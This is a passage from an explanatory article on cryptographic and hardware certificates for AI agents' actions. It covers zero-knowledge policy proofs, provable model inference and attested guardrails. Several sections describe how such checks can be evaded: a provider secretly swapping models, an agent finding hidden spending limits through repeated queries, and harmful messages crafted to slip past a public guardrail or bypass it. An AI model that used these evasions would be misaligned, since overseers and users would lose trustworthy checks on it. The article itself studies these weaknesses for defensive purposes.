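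In that example, a refusal can also reveal information. If the agency proves that its commission is at most 63 EUR but won't prove that it is at most 31 EUR, the family will suspect that it is between the two. It can't be sure, because the agency might have refused on principle, run out of time or hit a software fault. zkSecurity found seven bugs across three zkVMs (SP1, Pico and OpenVM), including completeness bugs, which can prevent an honest prover from certifying a true claim. The agency can reveal less by agreeing in advance which claims it will certify, and by preparing each certificate before it proposes the booking, so that the family never sees a failed attempt.

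The action is also visible, because the family has to know which hotel it is staying in. If the agent proposes the Belvedere whenever it meets the conditions, the family may guess that a commission is involved.

Timing can reveal more. Goldreich and colleagues' definition assumes the verifier can't infer anything from the delay between messages, which they note may be false in real applications. A zkVM generally takes longer to prove a longer run, so a slow certificate might reveal that the agency's records contain many bookings. Proof size can reveal the same thing in systems that don't compress proofs to a fixed length. The agency can prevent both leaks by padding every run to the same length and releasing certificates on a fixed schedule, but every proof then requires as much computation as the longest run.

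A non-interactive certificate made with Fiat–Shamir convinces anyone who checks it, whereas a transcript of the locked-box protocol would convince only the family. This helps in a dispute, but it also creates another leak, because the family can pass the certificate to the agency's competitors, who can then be sure the claim is true.

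## Certificates that hide the proof or the policy

Zero-knowledge proofs work on algebra, but people usually state policies in words or logic. Someone has to translate the policy into algebra, and a mistake in the translation can make a valid certificate worthless. If the translation is sound, a prover can hide private records, an entire formal proof or a secret algorithm. An operator can also hide the policy itself, but then it is less clear what an accepted certificate is worth.

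### Turning a policy into a polynomial

Gabbay proposes writing the policy in first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements built from words like "and", "or" and "for every". A compiler turns the policy into an expression that is zero when the policy holds and positive when it fails.

| Logic | Algebra | When the result is zero |
|---|---|---|
| s = t | (s − t)² | s and t are equal |
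| P and Q | P + Q | both parts are zero |
| P or Q | P · Q | at least one part is zero |
| P for every entry in a table | the sum of P over all entries | P is zero for every entry |
| s < t | 0 if true, 1 if false | the comparison is true |

Suppose a company's agent pays invoices. The policy is that the money must go to account 3 or account 7, and that the amount must equal the invoice. With r for the recipient, a for the amount and i for the invoice, the policy and its translation are:

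(r = 3 or r = 7) and a = i

(r − 3)² · (r − 7)² + (a − i)²

If the agent pays 250 EUR to account 7 for an invoice of 250 EUR, the result is 4² · 0² + 0² = 0, and the verifier accepts. If it sends the same amount to account 5, the result is 2² · (−2)² + 0² = 16, and the verifier rejects. The verifier rejects any positive result, regardless of its size.

The squares prevent one error from cancelling another. Without them, the expression would be (r − 3)(r − 7) + (a − i). A payment of 254 EUR to account 5 for the same invoice would give −4 + 4 = 0, although both the account and the amount are wrong. Squares are never negative, and neither are sums or products of non-negative numbers, so in Gabbay's translation a sum is zero only if every term is zero. He uses this fact to prove that the translation preserves the meaning of the policy.

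That argument holds for ordinary numbers, but many succinct proof systems calculate with remainders, as in the sum-check example. Modulo 101, a payment of 290 EUR to account 5 for the 250 EUR invoice gives 16 + 1,600 = 1,616, which is 16 · 101 and so counts as zero. Many larger moduli have the same problem. A compiler can avoid it by checking the two conditions separately or by using a proof system that handles ordinary integers. Gabbay names one such system, Zinc, as a suitable target, and says a practical compiler would use different encodings from the simple ones in his paper.

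If the recipient, amount and invoice are all public, the verifier can evaluate the expression without a certificate. A certificate is useful when the invoice is confidential or the policy covers many records. An agent that hides the invoice could invent one, so the policy must also require that the supplier signed it, as the hotels signed their prices, or that it matches an earlier commitment.

For calculations with many steps, the hidden data form a table in which each column points to the column it depends on. Gabbay's example is raising a number to a power. To certify that 2² = 4, the table has columns for 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4, and each of the later two points to the one before. A table with only the last column fails, even though 2² is 4, because that column points to one that is missing. A travel budget could work the same way, with each running total pointing to the total before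 the latest booking.

### What the certificate contains

Gabbay's certificate has six parts:

Cert = (policyID, action, pub, vk, paramsHash, π)

The *policyID* identifies the policy and the version of the compiler that translated it. The *action* is what the agent proposes to do, and *pub* is any other public data needed to check it. The verifier key, *vk*, and the fingerprint of the proof system's settings, *paramsHash*, specify how to check the proof. The proof is π. The verifier must compare the key and settings with ones it has already approved. Otherwise, an agent could supply the key for a more lenient policy.

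Gabbay states that a valid certificate doesn't prove that the policy was wisely chosen, the compiler is free of bugs, or the proof system's settings were managed properly. For example, a compiler that dropped the term (a − i)² would allow valid certificates for payments of any amount to account 7.

The logical translation is finished, but most of the practical system is still only planned. Gabbay describes the conversion to existing cryptographic systems as ongoing work, and a proposal for it by him and Andrew Mendelsohn was presented at a workshop in May 2026. Templates for common policies, comparisons of proof systems and independent reviews are future work. He gives no proving times, so it is unclear how his approach would compare in speed with running a checking program in a zkVM, which developers can already do. The main attraction of Gabbay's approach is that the two sides could agree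 on a logical formula directly, without first writing a program to enforce it.

### Hiding a formal proof

Gabbay's certificates hide the data that satisfy a policy. A formal proof can also be sensitive, because it may contain loop invariants that reveal how a program works.

*zkPi* (Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, 2024) describes a system that lets a prover show that it has a Lean proof of a public theorem without revealing the proof. Lean treats a theorem as a type and a proof as an expression, and accepts the proof if the expression has that type. Normally, Lean's checker works out the type by applying a sequence of small rules. For example, if f and g both turn numbers into numbers and a is a number, the checker first works out that g(a) is a number, then that f(g(a)) is a number.

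zkPi makes the prover write out all these steps in advance as a tree. The cryptographic proof then shows that each step follows from the steps it relies on and that the last one establishes the theorem. This is cheaper than running Lean's checker inside the proof system, because checking a finished tree is easier than constructing one. Each step is still expensive. It adds about 1,600 algebraic constraints, since the system must allow for every kind of rule in order to hide which one the prover used.

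Laufer and colleagues tried several examples, with these results:

| Theorem | Setup | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B" is equivalent to "B and A" | 1 minute | 23 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| If there are more pigeons than holes, some hole has at least two | 11 minutes | 4 minutes | 0.96 seconds |
| A function correctly removes duplicates from a list | 1.7 hours | 25 minutes | 11 seconds |
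| Insertion sort is correct | 5.5 hours | 49 minutes | 26 seconds |

Every certificate was 240 bytes, however long the Lean proof was. The setup depends on the maximum proof size it allows, and provers can reuse it for other theorems whose proofs fit within that size.

zkPi was also tested on 2,000 theorems from two Lean libraries, using a machine with eight processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory. With a limit of 30 minutes per theorem, including setup, it handled 57.9% of those from the standard library and 14.1% of those from mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics. The proving step never took more than about 4.5 minutes. Most failures came from the size of the proofs. The system ran out of memory or time on 62.6% of the mathlib theorems, partly because it proved each one from first principles instead of relying on theorems it had already certified. Automated proof-writing makes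 the problem worse. For one small theorem, a common Lean tool produced a proof with 4,060 steps, while another proof needed only 741.

About a fifth of the mathlib theorems failed because zkPi omits some of Lean's features. The most important is quotient types, which let mathematicians treat different representations, such as 1/2 and 2/4, as the same object. zkPi also leaves out eta-expansion, the rule that a function f is the same as the function that takes x and returns f(x), and some recursive types, such as lists whose type records their length. It handles definitions that apply at several levels of Lean's type hierarchy only if the prover first chooses a level. These omissions can prevent an honest prover from certifying a true theorem, but they don't let a prover certify a false one.

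The verifier learns a little more than the theorem. It sees upper limits on the number of proof steps and related quantities. The prover can disguise the true numbers by raising these limits, but this makes the proof slower. The verifier also sees the definitions of any recursive data types the proof uses and the list of axioms. The axioms have to be public because a prover could otherwise prove any statement by secretly assuming it.

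zkPi hides the proof, but a theorem about a particular program usually has to mention that program. One way round this is to prove only that the prover has some function with the right properties, as in the example that removes duplicates. The travel agency could prove in this way that it has a booking program that never exceeds 2,000 EUR. But the family would need separate evidence that this is the program handling its trip.

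### Running the whole Lean checker

In *microLean and macroLean*, a student project at MIT, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an existing Lean checker inside the zkVM SP1 to support all of Lean without designing a special circuit. Proving that n + m = m + n took about two minutes without hiding the proof and 16 minutes with zero-knowledge. Even a very short logical theorem took 15 minutes with zero-knowledge, because most of that time goes on a final step that takes roughly the same time for every theorem.

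The resulting certificate was about 4 kilobytes, compared with 61 kilobytes for the Lean proof. But checking the certificate took 0.28 seconds, and Lean checked the original proof in 0.0026 seconds. For theorems of this size, a verifier that is allowed to see the proof is better off running Lean.

Wang and colleagues also wrote a checker for a much simpler language, microLean. With it, they produced a zero-knowledge proof of the same fact about addition in 67 seconds, but they could not produce a certificate for the irrationality of the square root of 2. The two experiments suggest that general-purpose tools have made hidden Lean proofs much easier to build since zkPi, but that these proofs are not yet practical for certifying an agent's actions one at a time.

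### Hidden proofs that something is impossible

Many safety claims have the form "no combination of circumstances leads to a bad outcome." A solver can prove such a claim by showing that a formula describing the bad outcome is unsatisfiable, meaning that no values of its variables make it true.

One rule is enough to prove any contradiction between formulas made only of true-or-false statements. The rule is that "p or A" and "not p or B" together imply "A or B". Suppose a bad outcome requires "p or q", "not p or q", and "not q" to all be true. Applying the rule to the first two gives "q", which contradicts "not q", so the bad outcome is impossible. ZKUNSAT, a 2022 system by Luo and colleagues, lets a prover show that it has a proof of this kind without revealing the proof.

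Claims about budgets or computer memory also need arithmetic. In *ZKSMT*, Luick, Kolesar and colleagues extend the approach to proofs from SMT solvers, the automatic tools behind much software verification. Their system handles logic, equality and linear arithmetic on whole numbers. It works like a small processor whose instructions are rules of inference, and it checks a hidden proof one step at a time. When they ran an ordinary proof checker in a general zero-knowledge system, a six-step proof took almost two hours. Their specialised system was more than a thousand times faster on realistic examples, and it checked one 200,000-step proof in about three hours.

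The speed requires giving up some privacy. The verifier learns how many steps the proof has and how often it uses each rule, but not the order in which it uses them. According to Laufer and colleagues, ZKUNSAT and ZKSMT are interactive and lack succinct proofs, so they are less suitable than zkPi for a certificate that several parties will check later.

Specialised systems can also be limited in what they can express. ZKUNSAT proved the pigeonhole principle for a fixed number of pigeons faster than zkPi did, but it needs a separate proof for each number, and those proofs grow exponentially as the number increases. zkPi took four minutes to prove the principle for every number at once.

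Luick and colleagues want to help software vendors whose products need government certification. Auditors currently have to inspect cryptographic software for the US government, but a vendor may prefer to keep its source code secret. A complete alternative to inspection would have to prove that the secret source code meets the specification and that the distributed program behaves the same way as that code. ZKSMT provides the logical part of the first proof, but not the second proof.

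### Google's hidden quantum algorithm

In 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to support a research claim without publishing the details behind it. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reported that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography protecting many cryptocurrencies with fewer resources than researchers had thought. Publishing the details of the attack might help attackers, but asking people to take the claim on trust could cause unjustified panic. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) presented the proof as a way to let outsiders verify the claim without those details.

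The statement they proved is narrower than "we can break this cryptography". It concerns a quantum circuit, a fixed sequence of operations on quantum bits, for one calculation that the attack repeats: adding two points on an elliptic curve. For the version that uses the fewest quantum bits (qubits), the proof shows that Google has a circuit that:

- matches a published hash;
- uses at most 1,175 error-corrected qubits and 2.7 million of the most expensive operations;
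- gives the right answer on 9,024 test inputs.

The Fiat–Shamir method derives the test inputs from the circuit itself. A circuit that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass with probability at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1/2¹³⁰. The test has to be this strict because Fiat–Shamir lets a cheater privately try different circuits until one passes. An error rate of up to 1% is acceptable because it would make the attack fail at most 1% of the time.

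Getting from one addition to the whole attack takes ordinary published arithmetic. The attack needs 28 additions, each with a table lookup that costs another 3 · 2¹⁶ operations:

(2,700,000 + 3 · 2¹⁶) · 28 ≈ 81 million

This is within the 90 million that Google announced. The zero-knowledge proof doesn't cover this step, but other experts can check it for themselves.

Babbush and colleagues tested the circuit without a quantum computer by restricting it to operations that an ordinary computer can simulate and running the simulation inside SP1. They also point out the irony that the final proof relies on elliptic curves, so a sufficiently powerful quantum computer, which does not yet exist, could forge it.

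A more immediate weakness of the first version was Google's checking code. Wang and colleagues report that Trail of Bits, a security company, exploited bugs in that code to produce a valid proof that the company had an even more efficient algorithm, although it did not. In April 2026, Babbush and colleagues released a revised version that fixed a software bug affecting the proof's soundness. SP1 can prove that a checking program ran as written, but this is little help if the program accepts circuits it should reject.

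The forged proof doesn't show that Google's claim was false, and the revised paper uses the same circuits. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), an article on a specialist website, reports that others matched and improved on the hidden circuits within two months. If so, the claim was sound, but secrecy gave cryptocurrency developers little extra time to prepare.

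### Hiding the policy

In all these examples, the verifier can read the claim even if it can't see the evidence. Some organisations want to hide the rules as well. A bank doesn't publish its fraud rules, for example, because criminals would use them to avoid detection.

*ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026), a draft since July 2026, is a proposed standard for using secret rules to control agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. Suppose the family's bank screens payments this way, and the agency's agent wants to pay a hotel. The bank's policy engine evaluates the payment and issues a *verdict* with a zero-knowledge proof, because the agent doesn't know the rules and so can't prove that the payment complies. A program on the blockchain, the *guard*, releases the payment only if the verdict is "allow" and the proof is valid.

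The bank first registers a hash of its rules. Each proof then has to establish that:

- the rules used match the registered hash;
- the payment evaluated is the one named in the verdict;
- applying the rules to that payment gives the stated decision;
- the verdict's single-use number was calculated from the payment, so that nobody can use the verdict twice.

The verdict also names the agent, the only party that may use it, and an expiry time. Before releasing any money, the guard recalculates the payment's fingerprint and compares it with the one in the verdict. A verdict for a 900 EUR room therefore can't authorise a 1,500 EUR payment.

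A general program, the *interpreter*, receives the rules as private data and applies them. The bank can then change its rules every week without replacing the verifier key on every blockchain. But each proof takes more computation than it would with a program written for one fixed set of rules.

The published code tests the guard with a stand-in for the proof checker. These tests show that the guard correctly handles cases such as expired or reused verdicts, but not that it works with real proofs. The code also includes an interpreter with its own tests. Fatonie and colleagues give no proving times.

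### What is compliance with a secret rule worth?

The proof shows the family that the bank fixed its rules beforehand and applied them to this payment. The bank therefore can't quietly make an exception for a favoured hotel unless the rules already contain one, and it can't switch to different rules after a dispute. If the bank only signed a message saying "allowed", nobody else could tell whether it had applied any rules.

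But the family doesn't know whether the rules protect it. Fatonie and colleagues point out that a bank could register the single rule "always allow", and every proof would be valid. They therefore warn against treating a verdict as evidence that an action is safe. Similarly, an agent whose payment the bank refuses can't tell whether the bank applied a harsh rule correctly or a fair rule incorrectly.

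Somebody the family trusts therefore has to read the rules. The bank can show them privately to an auditor, who checks that they match the registered hash. The registry has to keep the hash of every past version so that an auditor can also investigate old decisions. Fatonie and colleagues consider an operator unaccountable if it shows its rules to nobody, and they encourage operators to publish who can demand to see the rules and on what grounds.

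Somebody also has to vouch for the interpreter. If it reads "at most 1,000 EUR" as "at least 1,000 EUR", it will repeat the mistake every time and still produce a valid proof. An auditor who reads only the rules would miss this. The operator can publish a record of who wrote and reviewed the interpreter, but that record could be false. The operator can also replace the interpreter later, which changes what every future verdict means, so the family or its auditor has to watch for replacements.

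The rules may not stay secret either. An agent that can request many verdicts could find a spending limit by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, as the family could with the agency's commission. Fatonie and colleagues require operators with simple rules to add random data before hashing, so that nobody can identify a rule by hashing guesses, but an agent could still make the repeated requests.

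The bank might be able to keep its fraud rules secret without asking the family to trust an auditor. It could publish one condition that matters to the family, such as a 2,000 EUR limit on the trip, and prove in zero-knowledge that its rules never allow a payment that breaks that condition. ERC-8354 doesn't include such a proof, and the amount of computation zkPi and ZKSMT need suggests that it would be practical only for fairly simple rules. But the bank would need a new proof only when it changed its rules, not for every payment.

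## Proving which model or safety filter ran

A certificate about process shows that a declared computation produced an output. Under ERC-8354 the computation is a bank applying its secret rules, but it could also be a language model answering a question or a filter checking a message. The travel contract accepts a hotel's rating as true because an agreed model produced it with an agreed prompt. If an outside company hosts that model, it could save money by running a smaller one, and a rating of 8 would look the same from either model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other savings that customers are unlikely to notice, such as rounding the model's numbers more coarsely, skipping some of its layers, or reusing an old answer to a similar request. The agency could also promise to filter outgoing messages for personal data and then leave the filter off.

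A provider can prove the computation cryptographically or run it on trusted hardware that signs a statement about what ran. The cryptographic proof takes a lot of computation, far more than the trusted hardware needs.

### Committing to the weights

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, set by training. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, and every later proof refers to that commitment, so the provider can't switch to other weights unnoticed. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes such a system for models with public weights. Its commitment is a short hash that anyone can recompute from the downloaded model.

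Sable isn't suitable for secret weights, because each proof reveals a small random part of the encoded weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover the whole model. FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, hides the weights. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), its commitment takes about 39 minutes to make and covers roughly 16 million requests, after which the provider has to make a new one.

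### Turning real numbers into integers

Language models usually calculate with floating-point numbers, which the chip rounds after each step, so the result can depend on the order in which the chip adds them. That difference can change a word, which can change everything the model writes afterwards. A proof needs equations that hold exactly, so the provider replaces the model with a version that uses only integers.

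For example, a weight of 0.30 might become 38, in units of 1/128, and an input of 1.7 might become 54, in units of 1/32. Their product is 38 · 54 = 2,052, in units of 1/4,096, or about 0.501. The exact answer is 0.51, so this conversion, called quantisation, has introduced a small error.

The integers also have to stay small because the proof system works with remainders. A sum that exceeds the modulus could let a false claim pass, as with the 290 EUR payment that counted as zero modulo 101. Sable keeps weights and inputs between −127 and 127 and adds at most 32,768 products at a time, so the total stays within about 529 million of zero, well below the modulus of about 2.13 billion.

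### Proving the matrix products

Most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose the provider claims:

```
1 2     5 6     19 22
3 4  ·  7 8  =  43 50
```

The verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2. It uses the 3 to combine the rows, adding 1 − 3 = −2 times the first row to 3 times the second. It uses the 2 to combine the columns, adding 1 − 2 = −1 times the first column to 2 times the second.

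- Combining the rows of the left matrix gives (7, 8).
- Combining the columns of the middle matrix gives (7, 9).
- Combining both the rows and the columns of the claimed product gives 121.

The claim passes because 7 · 7 + 8 · 9 = 121. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, the last combination would have given 127. The check would miss this error only if one of the random numbers were zero, and Sable draws them from a set of about 2¹²⁴ values.

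In a real model, a sum like 7 · 7 + 8 · 9 has thousands of terms, and the verifier doesn't have the matrices. Sum-check reduces the sum to a claim about one value from each matrix. The provider proves that the value from the weight matrix is consistent with the commitment. The other matrix came from the previous layer, so its value becomes the next claim to prove. The proof works backwards through the layers, starting at the model's answer and ending at the prompt, which the verifier already knows.

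### Looking up everything else

Between the matrix products, a model applies functions that are hard to express as simple polynomials. Softmax, for instance, uses exponentials to turn scores into proportions. Proof systems usually handle such functions with a public table of correct answers. A tiny table for e⁻ˣ, multiplied by 1,024 and rounded, would be:

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
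| Output | 1,024 | 377 | 139 | 51 |

The provider must show that every pair of input and output it used appears in the table. Random multipliers first turn each pair into a single number. Write a₁, a₂ and so on for the pairs the provider used, t₁, t₂ and so on for the pairs in the table, and m₁, m₂ and so on for how often it used each one. If every pair is genuine, then for any Z:

1/(Z − a₁) + 1/(Z − a₂) + … = m₁/(Z − t₁) + m₂/(Z − t₂) + …

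Suppose the provider uses the pair (1, 400) once. The left side then has a fraction that nothing on the right can match, and a random Z will almost certainly expose the difference. But if the provider used the false pair exactly as many times as the modulus, those fractions would add up to zero and go undetected. This could happen because a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) makes about 108 billion lookups. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into 103 groups, each smaller than the modulus.

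Lookups can also check rounding. To prove that 2,052 / 64 rounds to 32, the provider shows that 2,052 + 32 = 64 · 32 + 36 and looks up the remainder, 36, in a table of the numbers from 0 to 63. A false answer of 33 would need a remainder of −28, which isn't in the table.

A table that covered every 32-bit input would need more than four billion rows. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes one solution, splitting long inputs into pieces of 5 to 12 bits and using a small table for each. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which uses similar methods for proofs about training, softmax still took 56–64% of the proving time for models with one to two billion parameters (roughly, weights).

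Sable also proves how the model chose each token from its final scores. If the choice involves chance, the random numbers depend on a value from the customer, so the provider can't freely choose them. The proof covers the stopping rule too, because otherwise the provider could pass off a shortened answer as complete.

### The integer model is a different model

Solberg compared an integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, with the original. The two disagreed about the most likely next token at 13.7% of positions in ordinary text. Their test scores differed less. The integer version scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 83.2% for the original, and 88.0% on a set of school maths problems, against 88.6%.

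Even an honest provider can't expect to run the ordinary model and prove its answers afterwards. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 replies from an ordinary floating-point model with the integer model's choices, and none matched throughout. FlashProve has an optional rule that accepts some deviations, but Ticong points out that a reply could pass it and still have been generated in some other way.

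Song's system keeps the ordinary model and checks random samples of its work, allowing for small rounding differences. This avoids the integer model but weakens the guarantee. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. If the expert explains its rating in a paragraph, changing the rating from 5 to 8 alters only one token, well within that limit. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and increases the amount of proving work about 6.6-fold.

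### What the proofs cost

In 2024, zkLLM became the first system to prove inference (running a trained model) for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Recent systems are much faster.

| System | Model (parameters) | Tokens | Hardware | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2 (13 billion) | 2,048 | A100 GPU | 803 s |
| DeepProve (2026 test) | GPT-2 Small (0.1 billion) | 16 | 32 CPU threads | 104 s |
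| DeepProve (2026 test) | GPT-2 Large (0.8 billion) | 16 | 32 CPU threads | 526 s |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 93 s |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 398 s |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) | 24 × 1,024 | H100 GPU | 223 s |

The DeepProve figures come from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026). Dividing them by 16 would overstate the proving time per token for a longer text, because proofs for 32 tokens took only about 1.8 times as long as proofs for 4. Solberg also cites *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, which reports a time of 21.8 seconds for GPT-2 on a 16-core processor.

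Solberg supplies the zkLLM and FlashProve figures as well as his own. He works for MoonMath.ai, the company that developed Sable, but has published the code and the scripts behind his measurements. Sable was 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, partly because it ran on a faster GPU and doesn't hide the weights.

FlashProve does hide them. Its model is a mixture of experts that uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. The main benchmark checked one generated token in each 1,024-token request, but Ticong reports that checking every token of the reply made no measurable difference to the speed. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve covers 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds.

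Some older estimates of proving time are too high. *DiFR* (2025) cites a calculation that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, plus 23 days for commitments. That calculation repeats the whole procedure for every token. But the provider needs to commit to the weights only once, and Solberg explains that a single pass over the finished text can cover every token. zkLLM's 803-second proof covered 2,048 tokens, so proving the whole answer should have taken closer to a quarter of an hour.

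### A run of 100,000 tokens

Suppose an agent reads and writes 100,000 tokens in total while arranging the trip. If it splits them across many short, separate requests, FlashProve, at 110 tokens a second, would take about 15 minutes to generate the proofs on one GPU. The 98 proofs would take up about 1.8 gigabytes, and checking them one after another would take about 28 minutes on a 24-thread processor. Sable, working in pieces of 16,384 tokens, would take about 40 minutes to generate its proofs, at a cost of roughly $1.70 at the GPU price Solberg uses.

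A single long conversation is harder, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Solberg's times for four separate sequences of 4,096 tokens and one of 16,384 suggest this rough formula for a sequence of n tokens:

time in seconds ≈ 0.0125 · n + 0.00000072 · n²

By this estimate, 100,000 tokens would take about 2.3 hours and cost about $6. Sable can't handle that length yet because it ran out of GPU memory at 32,000 tokens, and FlashProve is limited to 1,024. An agent that rewrites or summarises its history between requests would need more proofs, because each request would then be based on a different text.

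A few dollars may be reasonable for an important decision, but the expense adds up for a provider with millions of customers. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model, and about 90 times as long as a fast conventional version. Help Net Security reports a similar overhead for FlashProve, 72 to 94 times per GPU. A provider that certified every answer would need dozens of times more hardware. It makes more sense to certify only the answers that matter most, such as the hotel ratings, or a random sample that the provider can't predict. Proving a 4,096-token rating would still delay the booking by about a minute and a half.

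### Letting trusted hardware sign

Remote attestation requires less computation, and Ciliberto and colleagues use it to check the Airlock's software. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, ICML 2026 workshop) applies the method to safety filters, or guardrails. A developer puts a public guardrail inside a wrapper program that all the agent's messages must pass through. When the wrapper starts, the hardware computes a hash of its code. The developer then loads the agent, which stays secret.

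For each response, the hardware signs two values:

- the hash of the wrapper program, including the guardrail;
- a hash of the user's request and the response together.

The user computes both hashes independently and checks the signature with the hardware platform's public key. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, the response came from the published wrapper. The first hash would differ if the agency had changed a line of the filter, and the second would differ if it had altered the message afterwards.

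Jin and colleagues tested the system on Amazon Web Services (AWS) with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Generating responses and running the guardrails took 25–38% longer than on an ordinary machine, although times varied widely between responses. Each signature took another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 0.005 seconds. The rented computer cost 18.5 times as much as a basic one because it needed far more memory, but the price was only 19 cents an hour. A Sable proof of 4,096 tokens costs as much as 20 minutes of that rental.

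That comparison makes the hardware look better than it should, because the agent's language model and Llama Guard 3, the model that screened messages for harmful content, both ran elsewhere. The wrapper called them over the internet, so the certificate shows that it sent each message to a service offering Llama Guard 3, but not that the service ran the genuine model. To show that, the developer would have to run the filter inside the protected area or get a separate certificate from the service.

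Jin and colleagues warn against presenting their certificates as proof of safety, for three reasons. Guardrails make mistakes, and in their test Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content. A dishonest developer can study the public guardrail and practise getting harmful messages past it. And if the private agent can run commands inside the protected area, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. They suggest restricting the private part to text instructions, which can't run as code.

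### Trusting mathematics or a manufacturer

A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on who owns the computer. In Sable, the estimated chance of accepting a false claim is about 1 in 2¹⁰³ per attempt, assuming the hash function behaves like a source of random answers. The software must also be correct, as the forged proof of Google's quantum algorithm showed. Anthropic used Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but Help Net Security reports that the company doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

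With an attestation, the family has to trust the company behind the hardware. According to Song, this means trusting the manufacturer's master keys, its built-in software, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use. In the test by Jin and colleagues, users also had to trust AWS to measure the program correctly and protect the signing keys.

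Attestation is also more convincing when the party that could gain from cheating doesn't own the hardware. A developer that rents a machine from AWS can't open it up, but a company that runs its own servers can tamper with them in private. If the company extracted a signing key, it could sign certificates for programs that never ran, and the family's check would accept them.

Besides its lower price, hardware can also run an ordinary floating-point model and keep the agency's instructions private. A Sable proof requires the customer to see the whole prompt, including any hidden instructions about hotels that pay a commission. This isn't a problem for the hotel-rating expert, because both sides have already agreed on its prompt, but it would be for the agency's own agent.

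### Linking the certificate to an evaluation

With either method, a valid certificate shows the family only that the declared computation ran, not that the model is safe or the filter effective. It doesn't even show that anyone has tested the model, because a provider can commit to any weights.

An independent evaluator can link the commitment to the model it tested. If it has access to the weights, it can compute the commitment from the files it tests and publish it with the results. If it can test the model only through the provider's service, it can require a proof with every test answer and record the commitment those proofs use. The family then checks that the proof for its hotel rating refers to that commitment. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this as a promising use of the technology because it lets an auditor find out whether the running model is the one that outsiders evaluated or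 a modified version.

The family must get the commitment from the evaluator or another source it trusts, not from the provider alone. For Sable, the family also needs a second hash, which fixes the lookup tables and other settings. Otherwise the provider could keep the right weights but change the answers by changing the tables.

The evaluator must also have tested what the provider serves. For a cryptographic proof, that means the integer version of the model, since good results for the original might not carry over to a version that often ranks a different next token first. The test should also use the provider's prompt, because the same weights can behave differently under different instructions. The evaluator would publish a filter's error rates with the hash of the program it tested, and the family would compare that hash with the one the hardware signed.

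## Learned verifiers for requirements that cannot be formalised

A filter's error rate on ordinary cases is a poor guide to its performance against an agent that looks for its mistakes. Yet for many requirements, the only available judge is a fallible one. Nobody can write a formula for whether a hotel suits a grandmother who walks with a stick, or whether a booking program does what the family asked for. The travel contract appoints an expert model to decide such questions and treats its verdict as fact. Some researchers have tried to train a better judge. They keep the prover and verifier of an interactive proof, but the verifier is a neural network that learns from examples which arguments to accept.

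### A game between two networks

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which two networks, a prover and a verifier, are given the same yes-or-no question. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover for getting the verifier to answer yes, whether or not yes is correct. They therefore cooperate when the correct answer is yes and compete when it is no.

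In one task, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The networks learn a simple protocol in which the prover sends a position and the verifier looks there. If the image has no plus, the prover sends the position of the most convincing patch it can find, and the verifier rejects it.

The competition is essential. When Anil and colleagues trained verifiers with fully cooperative provers, other provers could easily deceive them.

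### Why the verifier has to commit first

Training of this kind looks for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve by changing its own. Whether the equilibrium is a sound protocol depends on who chooses first. Anil and colleagues compared the possible orders:

| Order of choices | What can happen |
|---|---|
| The verifier sees the question before choosing its rule | It picks "always yes" or "always no", whichever is right this time, and needs no proof |
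| The prover commits, then the verifier, then the question arrives | The prover does best by revealing nothing useful |
| Both choose at once, then the question arrives | They can get stuck with a verifier that ignores the prover |
| The verifier commits before it sees the question, and the prover replies | The equilibria are exactly the sound and complete protocols |

The last order works because the prover will exploit any weakness in the rule the verifier has committed to, so the verifier can reduce its errors only by choosing a better rule. A family that publishes its checking program is in the same position, because the agency can study the program before replying.

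Hammond and Adam-Day found a gap in this result, which assumes that a verifier with no errors exists. Most interactive proofs allow a small chance of error. Without that assumption, the game can settle on a bad protocol, because the verifier minimises its average error. In their counterexample, one true claim comes up so often that the verifier prioritises accepting it, and so accepts false claims most of the time.

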